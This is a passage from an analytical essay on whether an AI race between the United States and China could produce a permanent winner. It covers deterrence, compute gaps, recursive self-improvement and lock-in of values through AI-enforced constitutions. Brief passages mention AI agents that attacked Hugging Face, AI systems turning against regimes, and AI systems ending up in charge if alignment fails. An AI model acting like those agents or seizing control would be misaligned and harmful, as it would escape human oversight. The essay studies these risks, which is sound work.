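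We can partly correct for that assumption. A hundredfold gap appeared in about 78% of the runs with self-reinforcing progress (1,942 of roughly 2,500) and about 5% of the runs without it (82 of roughly 1,500). Someone who thinks self-reinforcing progress has only a 10% chance of happening, but accepts all of Sytsma's other ranges, would therefore expect a hundredfold gap about 13% of the time, compared with about half the time across all the runs.

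The other ranges are also largely guesses. Sytsma drew both β and ρ from 0 to 1 because there is no evidence about either. To set the upper limit of 0.50 for self-reinforcement, he started from an estimate that fully automated research might make AI software improve four times as fast. He then assumed that half of this progress matters for the wider economy and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader. If followers could copy nearly everything, the true value would be far lower.

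The model also leaves out wars, alliances and most trade, and assumes that AI can do all human work and reliably does what its operators want. The model keeps the fading rates constant, although a follower very far behind has more to copy. Sytsma notes that if catching up became easier as the gap widened, the lead could become very large but wouldn't grow forever.

He also tested whether a follower could prevent a hundredfold gap by acting once the leader was five times richer. A strong effort to slow the leader's research and limit its hardware succeeded in 93% of the runs without an intelligence explosion, but in only about 12% of those with one. Acting earlier worked better. A state that believed its rival was close to an intelligence explosion would therefore have a reason to act before it was sure.

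### Why wealth might not bring control

A much richer state may still be unable to make its rivals obey. The American economy is more than ten times as large as Russia's and perhaps a thousand times as large as North Korea's, but the United States can't dictate to either, largely because both have nuclear weapons. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani argued in a podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organization, that a rival's nuclear weapons limit even a state with far better technology, so long as nuclear deterrence survives.

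To escape the limit, the leader would have to destroy nearly all of its rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could launch them. Rodriguez, who interviewed Winter-Levy and Lalwani, notes that even a 95% effective first strike would be a gamble. China had about 600 warheads in 2025, so such a strike would leave it with about 30, enough to kill many millions of people. But a very fast takeoff might give a rival too little time to protect its weapons. Deterrence also doesn't rule out every kind of coercion, since few governments would start a nuclear war over a trade rule.

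In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues instead that a large enough lead in AI could let one power disarm another. The political scientist Alex Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, considers this very unlikely because nuclear weapons are easier to hide than to find, stopping a missile is harder than firing one, and even one strike that got through could do intolerable damage. These are facts about present technology. If AI did a century of military research in a decade, as Aschenbrenner expects, hiding submarines might no longer be easier than finding them. But the leading state would need to be sure it could find them before it attacked, and it couldn't run a full test.

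Weisiger thinks that intelligence and speed would be less decisive in ordinary wars too. Opponents try to be unpredictable, so even a perfect strategist would sometimes lose. Germany's defeat of France in 1940 looks brilliant now, but the Allies could have cut off the advancing army if they had understood the plan sooner. AI might have found the same plan, but it would still have been risky. In Ukraine, both sides have countered drones with jamming and nets, and an army has to keep replacing the equipment it loses.

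Weisiger is probably too confident that AI would have no reliable way into systems that are disconnected from the internet. The Stuxnet program, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges at a disconnected Iranian nuclear plant around 2010. His strongest point is that the United States easily defeated the armies of Afghanistan and Iraq but couldn't establish the governments it wanted. Better weapons would not have solved that problem, though Amodei fears that AI would also make it much easier to police a conquered population.

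These limits make complete world domination much less likely than a large economic lead. A leader could leave nuclear-armed rivals alone and still have enormous influence over countries that lack nuclear weapons and need its technology. That would be a larger version of Britain's position in the nineteenth century, and it could last as long as the economic lead.

### The gap between the United States and China

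Estimates of China's position in late 2026 seem to contradict one another. According to Stanford University's *AI Index*, quoted in Business Today (2026), the performance gap between American and Chinese models "has effectively closed". The best American model led by 2.7% in March. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put the difference at around 3%. But the research group Epoch AI found that from 2023 to about the end of 2025, every frontier model was American and Chinese models lagged by seven months on average, with a range of 4 to 14 months.

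Much of the disagreement is about which units to use. Epoch AI combines many tests into one index and reports that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, or about 8 points every seven months. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored about 152, so an 8-point gap could be described as seven months or as 5%. Months are more useful here because the index has no natural zero and a small difference in score can separate a model that finishes a job from one that fails.

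The lag may have shrunk in early 2026 and then begun to grow. Epoch AI found that from January to May the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and which are mostly Chinese, were on average four months behind the best closed ones. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported at the end of November that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind, and attributed this to export controls, the immaturity of Chinese chips and a crackdown on distillation (training one model on another's answers).

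If Chinese laboratories keep up partly by distilling American models, the current lag doesn't show how far behind they would be on their own. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate China's homegrown capabilities from those it gets from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips and espionage. They ask how the gap would change if American companies slowed down. A follower that depends on copying would have less to copy, so it might slow down too. Its dependence is also good evidence that a leader's capabilities spread to its rivals, at least until the leader finds a way to stop the copying.

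The gap in computing power is far larger than the gap in models. Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times as much computing power as China, and the gap also shows in individual data centres. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, had the computing power of about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in November 2026. The largest site in the world had that much in August 2024. Epoch AI finds that the record has since doubled every seven months, which would put it above a million H100s by now, about 14 times as much as Horinger.

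China can't easily make up the difference by producing its own chips. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory, an essential part of AI chips, as Huawei. It expects this ratio to fall to 11 by 2028, but Nvidia's advantage in computing power per unit of memory should meanwhile grow from nearly 3 times to 9. Multiplying the two ratios suggests that Huawei's total output, measured in computing power, will rise from less than a two-hundredth of Nvidia's to about a hundredth.

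American policy could change this quickly. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give the country more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Smuggling and the rental of chips abroad also make the estimates uncertain. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the American government can't know how China uses computing power unless it requires providers to identify their customers.

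So far, the United States has had a large lead in computing power but a lead of only months in models. Alexander's view of AI explains this well. But economic growth depends less on having the best model than on how widely a country can use AI, and a shortage of chips limits use as well as training. China, however, installed more than half of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics. If growth after AGI depends mainly on factories and machines, as Davidson thinks it might, China could pull away even if an American company builds AGI first.

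### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

Because self-reinforcing progress has such a large effect in Sytsma's model, the best evidence on premise 1 would be a measurement of how much AI already speeds up AI research. The public evidence is still poor. In May, METR (2026), which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risk of self-reinforcing progress and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its own staff. METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse, and its earlier research had shown that people answer such questions inaccurately. METR also criticized Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all of it.

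Later evidence suggests that AI is speeding up research. A note that METR published in the summer argued that AI was plausibly making Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the forecasting group AI Futures Project moved its forecasts much earlier, mainly because of an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one laboratory.

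AI could be speeding up research even though Epoch AI's index follows a straight line. Faster research should bend the line upwards if each point takes the same amount of research, but the index is only one way of scaling test results, and each further point may take more research than the last. The line could stay straight if the problems are getting harder about as fast as AI speeds up the work.

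AI can speed up research without making progress self-sustaining. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discuss the difference in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which METR published in July. If AI makes researchers twice as productive, but each further improvement is three times as hard to find as the last, progress will slow down. It keeps accelerating only if each improvement in AI speeds up research by more than it raises the difficulty of finding the next one.

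Even self-sustaining progress would not necessarily widen the gap between countries, since both sides would speed up if Chinese laboratories could use equally good AI for their own research. But if they remained seven months behind while both sides progressed twice as fast, the gap on Epoch AI's index would double from about 8 points to 16. If AI research sped up tenfold, a seven-month lead would equal almost six years of progress at today's rate.

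Whether the lag stays at seven months depends on what Chinese laboratories can still copy. They can distil an American model only if they can get answers from it. If an American company kept its best model for its own research instead of selling access, distillation would be much harder, and its rivals would have to rely on spies, published papers and their own ideas.

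## Whether AI could make a winner's values permanent

A state that won an overwhelming lead would still have to keep it. Past winners usually lost power because the ruler died, the heirs wanted something else, the army changed sides, an invention upset the economy or foreigners invaded. If these causes of change persist, the effects of a victory in AI will probably fade, as the effects of most other victories did. Several researchers argue that AI could remove nearly all of these causes.

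### What lock-in means

The most careful version of the argument is Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). By their definition, a feature of the world becomes locked in at a particular time if two conditions hold:

- Before that time, there is notable uncertainty about how the feature will turn out in the long run.
- After that time, far fewer possibilities have more than a trivial probability.

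The world can keep changing after lock-in. Human extinction counts as lock-in, and so does the moment when independent groups leave Earth in so many directions that nobody can ever coordinate them again, even if each group keeps changing. Finnveden and colleagues worry most about "global value lock-in", after which all powerful actors hold values from a much smaller set than before and are very unlikely to adopt any outside it.

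"AGI and Lock-In" claims that AGI would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. It says much less about whether anyone would want to build them.

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill calls this the best definition he knows, but he prefers to avoid the term "lock-in" because it suggests a state that nobody can leave. In some of the most important cases, the rulers could change course but never do. The definition also has no sharp boundary. Most people would call it lock-in if an event raised the chance that most of the world would be under one-party rule in the year 3000 from 30% to 95%, but they might disagree if it raised the chance only to 50%.

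MacAskill uses the term "persistent path-dependence" instead of "lock-in". He means effects that could easily not have happened, that last for a meaningful fraction of civilization's lifespan, and that predictably make the future better or worse. One of his examples is whether the United States or China becomes dominant after someone builds superintelligence. The winner's government might later change dramatically, but its victory could still affect how well the distant future goes. *Here Are The Pathways*, an essay on LessWrong, grants that MacAskill's term may be more precise but keeps "lock-in" because it is shorter.

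### A constitution that AI enforces

Suppose that a dominant state wants its constitution to last forever. MacAskill, who takes the idea from Finnveden and colleagues, describes four steps:

1. Train an AI system to understand the constitution and to have its enforcement as its goal.
2. Give the system the power to enforce it. The system might run the country, or the state might build all its military and police robots to obey the constitution and to consult the system in disputes.
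3. Store copies of the system's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, in many places.
4. As later systems learn and change, load the original again to check that they still have the same goal.

Training the system requires solving the alignment problem, which is how to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals their makers intend. Nobody has solved it yet. But Finnveden and colleagues point out that a dominant state could succeed by solving an easier version. Human-level AI would be enough, and the state could ban rival systems, so it could use slow, expensive ones that it had tested thoroughly.

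Giving AI the power to enforce the constitution would end the dependence on human soldiers that Aschenbrenner described. In December 1989 the Romanian army changed sides, and Nicolae Ceaușescu's government fell within days. Robots loyal to a constitution wouldn't change sides, and AI could also watch for plots. Finnveden and colleagues estimated in 2022 that enough computing power to match a human brain cost about $10 an hour to rent. At that price, assigning one AI watcher to each of the world's eight billion people would have cost about $700 trillion a year, several times the world's output. A hundredfold fall in the price would cut this to $7 trillion. Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant state could manage with far less, because it would mainly need to stop people from building rival armies or weapons of mass destruction, or leaving for unclaimed parts of space.

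Storing the copies is the easy part. If a state keeps three copies, and any given digit has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong in each, at least two copies will have the same digit wrong only about three times in a trillion. Taking the majority value for each digit will therefore almost always recover the original. This works only if the errors are independent, so the copies must be far enough apart that one earthquake can't destroy them all.

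Checking later AI systems against the original would be new, because past rulers could preserve a text but couldn't control how later generations read it. Justinian banned commentaries on his Digest, yet by the thirteenth century the Bologna scholar Accursius had compiled nearly 100,000 notes on Justinian's laws. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1896 that the Fourteenth Amendment allowed racial segregation, and in 1954 that it forbade segregation in schools, though the amendment's wording hadn't changed. MacAskill compares reloading the original AI to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution. The Congress that proposed the Fourteenth Amendment also funded segregated schools in Washington, so the ghosts of its members might well have upheld segregation, and even a good constitution could do great harm if its first interpreters had the final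 say forever.

The reloaded system would also know nothing about the intervening centuries, so someone would have to brief it, and the briefing might sway its judgement. Finnveden and colleagues suggest loading many copies, briefing each one differently, and letting them argue before they vote. If a question still divided them, the state could choose a safe but mediocre answer and ban further inquiry. In the extreme case, it could halt philosophy or even technological progress. They think an institution could probably eliminate nearly all drift in its goals, but they admit they can't rule out every source of it.

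AI could make values permanent without one state ruling the world. A country could lock in its own constitution, or two countries could sign a treaty and build their armed forces to obey it. Each would need to verify the real goals of the other's AI systems, which nobody can yet do reliably. If the United States and China managed this, the terms of their treaty could matter more in the long run than which of them was ahead when they signed it.

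### Other causes of change that AI could remove

Even the most successful ruler eventually dies. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind, or training an AI to imitate him closely, and then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Medicine that stopped ageing could also keep a ruler in office.

The evidence on how much a dictator's death matters is mixed. When a dictator dies of natural causes, the regime usually survives. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, who found that without ageing the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer, since most lose power in other ways. Jacob Nyrup of the University of Oslo reports that the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950. This may be because they have become harder to remove or just because they live longer.

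But a regime can survive its leader's death and still change direction. Three years after Stalin died in 1953, his successor Nikita Khrushchev denounced him. Two years after Mao died in 1976, China began its market reforms. The economist Bryan Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in both countries. The dictators in Sandberg's data also relied on human guards and generals. A ruler who never aged and commanded a loyal robot army would be much harder to remove.

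Successors often disappoint the people who choose them. General Franco supervised Juan Carlos's education from age ten and made him swear loyalty to the principles of the regime. Less than two years after Franco died in 1975, Spain held free elections with Juan Carlos as king. If most new minds were AI systems, their makers could choose what those minds wanted, and parents or governments might eventually be able to do the same with children. MacAskill expects that most people in a dictatorship that did this would sincerely support it, so the ruler would hardly need to watch them. A democracy could make the same mistake by giving every new mind the moral opinions of the current majority.

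Values could also become fixed without anyone planning it. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) presents a mathematical model of how people, institutions and AI systems influence one another's values. When the model includes a fixed set of values chosen by AI developers, these keep pulling people's values towards the centre and make subcultures less distinct. The model can't show how strong this effect would be in real life, but it suggests how a company's decisions about its AI systems could have lasting effects even if no government used those systems to rule.

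People also change their minds. Mikhail Gorbachev spent more than thirty years in the Soviet Communist Party before he became its leader and began the reforms that ended its monopoly on power. MacAskill thinks people may eventually be able to edit their own beliefs and preferences precisely. A religious zealot could make his faith immune to evidence, and a party official could prove his loyalty by making it irrevocable. Someone could also choose a preference that includes keeping it, such as a wish to obey a certain teacher and never to lose that wish.

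Inventions have upset many settled societies. The printing press helped Protestantism spread, and farming favoured more hierarchical societies than foraging did. This source of change would run out at "technological maturity", when a civilization has discovered nearly everything it can. Long before then, though, an intelligence explosion would probably produce more disruptive inventions in a few years than any government has ever faced. Finnveden and colleagues reply that a regime with overwhelming power could survive them, since hardly any invention would help a powerless faction enough to overthrow it.

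If a single dominant power governed the world, it would have no foreign enemies to defeat it and no foreign countries for its people to compare it with. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years because other countries defeated it. Caplan argues that Soviet officials lost faith in communism partly because people in freer countries were obviously richer and happier.

Several powers could also keep their positions permanently if defence became much easier than attack. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that advanced AI could let a country commit irrevocably to retaliating against an attack, even if it would harm itself by doing so. That would make conquest much less attractive.

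Settled space might be even easier to defend. An attacker would have to cross many light-years, and the defender would probably see it coming. The defender could keep moving its equipment unpredictably, or surround its star with dust, since a ship travelling near the speed of light would cause a violent explosion whenever it hit a grain. MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that star systems favour the defender, in which case the first division of the stars could last indefinitely. He adds that fixed borders alone wouldn't amount to lock-in, because ideas could still cross them.

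The philosopher Phil Torres expects the opposite. In *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* (Nautilus, 2018), he argues that distant settlements would diverge in language, religion and even species, that they would come to distrust one another, and that no government could keep order among them. Even a message to a planet of the nearby star Gliese 581 takes about 20 years to arrive. Torres also expects weapons to outpace defences.

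Finnveden and colleagues address the drift but not the weapons. They suggest that every expedition could carry the same values, protected against copying errors, and agreed procedures for settling differences if two settlements met again. That could work for settlements run by AI systems, but human settlers would probably drift apart as Torres describes. Even then, the first settlers could have a lasting influence. Most countries in the Americas became independent long ago, but their people still mainly speak the languages of the European states that colonized them.

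Distance is much less of a problem within the solar system. Signals from Earth take 4 to 24 minutes to reach Mars, according to The Space Review, while a Roman governor on a distant frontier might have waited weeks for a letter from the emperor.

### How temporary control could become permanent

A winner wouldn't need all these technologies at the start. MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders can be fairly sure of staying in power for 10 years. They use that time to secure another 20 years, and those 20 to secure another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity", by analogy with the idea that people could live indefinitely if medicine added more than a year to their life expectancy every year.

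Whether this process ends in permanent control depends on how quickly the risk of losing power falls. Suppose the stages last 10, 20, 40 years and so on, and the government has a 90% chance of surviving each one. It then has a 12% chance of surviving twenty stages, which cover more than ten million years, but its chance of survival falls towards zero as more stages pass. If the government instead halves the risk at each stage, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, it has about an 81% chance of lasting forever.

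MacAskill notes in a footnote that a government can last forever only if its yearly risk of falling shrinks faster than 1/t, where t is the time since it took power. If each stage of its rule lasts twice as long as the one before but carries the same total risk, the yearly risk shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/t, which is just too slow. If the yearly risk is constant, as in Tarsney's model, the government is certain to fall eventually.

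A group in power can extend its control to more things over time, as well as make it last longer. It might begin by securing only its own position and later fix particular laws or values, without ever having had an overall plan. The outcome could therefore become irreversible years before anyone had the technology for permanent control. This makes the first years of a lead more important, and it also means that people at the time might not notice when the outcome was settled.

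In *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, MacAskill describes two benign ways a leading country could use its lead. It could pause AI development for a month, decide that it needs more time to think, and extend the pause. It could also invite every country to a one-month convention, which would adopt a temporary constitution that expires after a year. A state that is unsure of its own values could use either approach to keep other possibilities open.

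### MacAskill's estimate

MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes differ, will fall by about a third this century. Suppose the long-run future will be either good or bad, and the chances are now even. An expected fall of a third could then mean a one-in-three chance that this century settles the outcome completely and a two-in-three chance that it changes nothing. It could also mean that this century is certain to move the chance of a good future to either 79% or 21%.

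MacAskill bases the estimate on several judgements. In August 2025 the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 77% chance of AGI by 2045 and 90% by 2100. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* puts the chance that an intelligence explosion begins within ten years at more than one in three. MacAskill expects such an explosion to leave one country or alliance far more powerful than the rest. Because rulers have often tried to entrench themselves, he thinks its leaders probably would too. One of his examples is Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, which began in 1209. The crusade killed about 200,000 people, and the sect had disappeared from Europe by 1350.

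These are reasons to think the figure is well above zero, but MacAskill gives no calculation that leads to a third rather than a tenth or a half. The estimate also isn't specifically about which country wins. It includes human extinction and AI takeover, though he attributes most of the fall in variance to other causes, which must therefore account for more than a sixth of the total variance. Part of that share would depend on choices that either country might make, such as how to divide the stars or what to let people do to their own minds.

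### Reasons to doubt permanence

In *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021), Holden Karnofsky called lock-in one of the weakest points in his own case that this could be the most important century in history.

Hanson argues in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022) that living forever doesn't keep anyone's values stable. Firms, cities and nations can outlive all their members, but their values often change a great deal. Software doesn't age either, yet it "rots" as the systems around it change. However, firms and nations change partly because new people join them, and they can't reload their founders to check on the newcomers, as might be possible with AI. Hanson's argument applies better to an immortal human ruler, who might grow bored or repent after a few centuries. MacAskill accepts that a dictator might give up power, but thinks that someone who never has to face criticism is less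 likely to reconsider. Finnveden and colleagues concede more, saying that perhaps almost nobody would build an institution whose goals they themselves couldn't later change.

Alignment may also fail. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run, because AI agents will develop in unpredictable ways and may turn against the regime. The AI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were certainly unreliable. But unreliable AI wouldn't necessarily bring back the ordinary turnover of governments. Finnveden and colleagues expect that AI systems would end up in charge if alignment failed badly enough. A milder failure might only make the regime less stable, so that it fell after a century or two, as others have.

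In *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), the philosopher Eric Schliesser objects that the argument depends on the great powers agreeing to create a permanent institution, which he considers utopian. Finnveden and colleagues do discuss that case. But the argument could also rest on conquest, an overwhelming economic lead or lock-in within one country, so it requires only that one state dominate or that several hold their positions. Schliesser is more persuasive when he says that MacAskill treats technology as the cause of lock-in and pays too little attention to the institutions that keep a society's values diverse. If two countries had the same AI but only one had independent courts and a divided army, a ruler could lock in the other's values much more easily.

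History also gives reason to doubt permanence. China's First Emperor expected his Qin dynasty to last ten thousand generations, and it lasted 15 years. MacAskill replies that past change doesn't guarantee future change, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but always comes to rest. The comparison shows that permanence is possible, but not that history works this way. A better reply is that the Qin dynasty fell because of deaths, rebellions and disputed successions. AI might remove these causes, and the dynasty's fall provides little evidence about a regime without them.

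### Which of these mechanisms Rome had

In the *Aeneid*, which Virgil wrote about 120 years after Rome destroyed Carthage, the god Jupiter promises the Romans an empire without end. The last emperor in Italy lost his throne in AD 476.

In ancient Rome, temporary control became long-lasting. In 27 BC the Senate gave Augustus a ten-year command of the provinces that held most of the army. It kept renewing the command until he died in AD 14, and rule by one man continued for centuries after that. But individual emperors never became much more secure. In the fifty years after 235, more than twenty men held the title, and most of them died violently.

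The Romans had weak versions of two other mechanisms. Between 98 and 161, four emperors in a row came to power as adopted sons, so their predecessors could choose adults whose character they knew. Then Marcus Aurelius left the empire to his own son, Commodus, whose courtiers had him strangled in 192. The Romans also preserved their laws in writing, though not very securely. Nearly all the surviving text of the Digest, a collection of Roman jurists' writings, comes from a single sixth-century manuscript, now in Florence, and later readers could not ask the jurists what they had meant.

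Rome could not prevent death, make anyone's beliefs permanent or protect itself from unexpected change. A plague that arrived in 165 killed millions of its people.

Of MacAskill's mechanisms, Rome came closest to achieving dominance over its neighbours. No Mediterranean state could match it after 146 BC, but its politics still changed, and within a century Caesar and Pompey were fighting each other for control of the state.

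## What would differ between an American and a Chinese lead

The longer a winner could stay in power, the more it matters what that winner would do. Premise 2 is that the two plausible winners would act differently. The United States and China differ today, but the argument for racing depends on differences that would survive transformative AI and still matter after the present leaders are gone.

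### The case for an American lead

Few writers have compared the two futures in any detail. OscarD (2025) does so in *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?* He works in international AI governance, isn't American, and claims no particular expertise on China. He takes a mostly utilitarian view, judging a future by the welfare of everyone in it, and starts by dropping several of the usual arguments.

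OscarD argues that the party's persecution of Uyghurs and Tibetans would barely affect the total if trillions of people eventually lived under Chinese rule, because nearly all of them would be culturally Han Chinese. This is bleak reassurance, since minorities would suffer little in that future mainly because assimilation had already eliminated them. He acknowledges that such a future looks considerably worse to anyone who values diversity, democracy or human rights for their own sake.

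OscarD thinks speech in China might even become freer. Governments police speech because they fear revolt, so if everyone knew that superintelligence had made revolt impossible, the party could let people complain. He isn't confident of this, because authoritarian governments have rarely relaxed once they felt secure, and the freedom to complain has little value if complaints can never change anything. He also expects that AI could run a planned economy well enough to avoid disasters like the Great Leap Forward, in which tens of millions of people starved.

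He concludes that the average person in a Chinese-led future would probably live fairly well, but that it would miss most of the value a better future could have. He thinks the best futures will need moral ideas that hardly anyone holds yet. Over recent centuries, concern for women, minorities, animals and future people grew mostly in the West and reached China later, if at all. A country where people can publish, argue and found movements is more likely to continue this process than one with an official doctrine.

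This argument can hold even if the difference in probability is small. Suppose an excellent future is worth 100 times as much as a fairly good one, and the chance of reaching it is 5% after an American victory and 2% after a Chinese one. The American victory is then worth about twice as much (5.95 against 2.98), even though either would most likely lead to the same fairly good future. Nobody can measure a difference between 2% and 5%, so the conclusion depends on a judgement about which society is better at moral discovery.

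When a commenter on *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?* asked for evidence that moral philosophy is weaker in China, OscarD replied that the claim was based more on impressions than on data. Another commenter pointed out that the Mohists had a theory much like utilitarianism long before Europeans did, and that Marxism came to China from the West. Open societies in nineteenth-century Europe also produced scientific racism. Free debate produces bad moral ideas as well as good ones, and its advantage is that people can attack the bad ones. This argument is close to Aschenbrenner's case for democracy, and it is easier to defend than the claim that the West has a better record.

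The evidence on animals is mixed too. OscarD thinks Western countries are more likely to extend moral concern to them, which could matter a lot if the future contains vast numbers of animals or digital minds. But China's agriculture ministry included lab-grown meat in a five-year plan in 2022, while Florida banned its sale in 2024. One commenter suggested that China might adopt meat alternatives sooner because of its practical attitude to technology. That would help animals without anyone caring more about them, so we can infer little from it about how China would treat digital minds.

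Another reader hoped that a communist party would share the wealth from AI more equally than American companies would. Xi Jinping gave some reason to doubt this in a 2021 speech on "common prosperity", when he warned against welfare policies that support lazy people. OscarD worries that once a state no longer needs its people's labour, only political power will protect their interests, and Chinese citizens have little of it.

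His remaining argument is that a Chinese leader would do less to prevent AI from escaping human control. Most research on this danger has come from the West, and because China is now behind, any lead it gained would probably be narrow and leave little time for caution. The point about narrow leads, like Aschenbrenner's version of this argument, would favour China if China were ahead and the US behind.

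A LessWrong essay, *China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse* (2026), argues that the Chinese Communist Party is preoccupied with keeping power and so has a strong reason to fear any AI it can't control. The essay notes that Beijing refused Nvidia's H200 chips after Washington lifted its ban, and publicized court rulings that protect workers from replacement by AI. Both actions suggest that China will accept slower progress for other goals, though the refusal may simply have protected Chinese chipmakers. The essay also acknowledges that officials in authoritarian states hesitate to report problems, as at Chernobyl. Erich Grunewald, replying to *Why should I assume CCP AGI is worse than USG AGI* (2025), lists opacity, censorship and state control of the media as reasons against Chinese development, whatever values the AI would have. The party may well want to control AI, but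 its censorship could keep it from learning in time that it was failing to do so.

### How the comparison looks from China

The stated position of Chinese officials is that no country, including China, should be in charge of the world. Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 says that all countries have an equal right to develop AI, whatever their social system, and opposes exclusive groups that hold other countries back. The government also rejects the description of China as undemocratic. Its 2021 white paper *China: Democracy That Works* argues that no single model of democracy suits every country, and that people should judge a system by whether the public takes part in government between elections and has its needs met.

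If Beijing keeps to its stated policy of not interfering in other countries' internal affairs, a Chinese-led order would put less pressure on them to change their political systems than an American-led one. It would also leave people living under other dictatorships without outside help. Hong Kong is one reason to doubt that Beijing would keep to this policy. In 1984 China promised to leave the city's way of life unchanged for fifty years after 1997, but in 2020 it imposed a security law that ended most organized opposition. Beijing regards Hong Kong as a domestic matter, though, so this is only partial evidence of how it would treat foreign countries.

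Nathan Labenz, an American podcaster, spent two weeks in China in 2026 and described the view from Beijing in The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China #3*. He traces Chinese anger at American chip controls to the "century of humiliation" (1839–1949), when better-armed foreign powers repeatedly defeated the country. The Chinese concluded that technological weakness is extremely dangerous. Labenz reports that nobody he met spoke of a race, that Chinese researchers have a real culture of AI safety, and that one person feared war. He had agreed not to name the people he met, so listeners can't tell how representative they were.

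Some Chinese scholars criticize Western democracy without defending the party. Bai Tongdong, a philosopher at Fudan University, argues in *Against Political Equality* (2019) that elected governments neglect foreigners and future generations because neither can vote. He proposes a Confucian system that keeps the rule of law and basic liberties but balances an elected chamber with one whose members are chosen for ability and public spirit. His criticism is a serious one for anyone who cares about the long run, but it doesn't favour the present Chinese government, which has neither the elected chamber nor the liberties.

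Statements from inside China are incomplete evidence of what people there think. One participant in the forum thread *What are the arguments that support China building AGI* asked whether anyone on a Chinese forum could safely argue that the United States would be the better steward of AI. In *May I join this diaspora dissent community lol*, a Chinese machine-learning practitioner in the dissident diaspora feared that AGI would be "the most powerful governing tool humanity has seen yet", and thought China's zero-COVID policy had given a first taste of life under such a tool.

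### Separating culture from government

OscarD cites Taiwan to show that he objects to the party's system of government rather than to Chinese values. Most of Taiwan's 23 million people speak Mandarin and share much of the mainland's religious and family life. Yet Freedom House, an American organization, gave Taiwan 94 points out of 100 in its 2025 ratings of political rights and civil liberties, compared with 84 for the United States and 9 for China. Taiwan has had an animal protection law since 1998, while the mainland still has no general law against cruelty to animals. In 2019 Taiwan became the first place in Asia to legalize same-sex marriage.

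Taiwan also casts doubt on cultural explanations of generosity. OscarD mentions, without giving it much weight, that charitable donations are 0.03% of GDP in China and 1.44% in the United States. But Tzu Chi, a Buddhist charity founded in Taiwan in 1966, has millions of supporters. Chinese culture evidently doesn't prevent large-scale giving, though distrust of charities and limits on independent organizations may do so.

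Taiwan was itself a one-party dictatorship under the Kuomintang, a party organized on Soviet lines that ruled under martial law from 1949 to 1987. Voters first chose a president directly in 1996. Taiwan and China, like divided Germany and Korea, show how differently people with a common culture can be governed. The comparison is imperfect because Japan ruled Taiwan from 1895 to 1945, the United States has protected it since, and its people are much richer than mainlanders. Life satisfaction also doesn't closely match the form of government. A commenter cited World Happiness Report scores of 6.7 out of 10 for Taiwan, 5.9 for China, and only 6.0 for South Korea, which is also rich and democratic.

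The table sorts the claimed differences by what each mainly depends on.

| Claimed difference | Mainly depends on | What could end it |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom to criticize rulers and found movements | System of government | Reform in China, or the end of American democracy |
| Concern for animals, strangers and future people | Culture, wealth and government | Rising incomes and new moral movements |
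| Willingness to take advice, share wealth and give up power | Current leaders | A change of leader |
| Safety work, and which orders AI refuses | AI developers | New managers, new laws or government pressure |

The difference in government is the best supported of these. The difference between leaders could matter more if AI concentrates power in a few people. One of OscarD's readers argued that the crucial question would then be how those people decide what to do, including whether they would try to become wiser. Another reader thought the essay treated the Chinese Communist Party as unchanging, although the worldview of China's leaders has changed several times in the past century. OscarD replied that superintelligence could stop such changes, so the values of whoever held power at the time might last.

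### Whether American democracy would survive the transition

Comparing the two systems of government is useful only if the American one lasts. In 2026 Anthropic asked the Pentagon for assurances that it would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused to accept restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. In August a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, but in September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation two to one (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026).

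An American company could refuse its government and win in one court. In China, regulators halted Ant Group's stock-market listing in 2020, days after its founder, Jack Ma, publicly criticized them, and Ma largely disappeared from view. But the American appeals judges accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. If other courts agree, developers will find it harder to stop a government from misusing AI.

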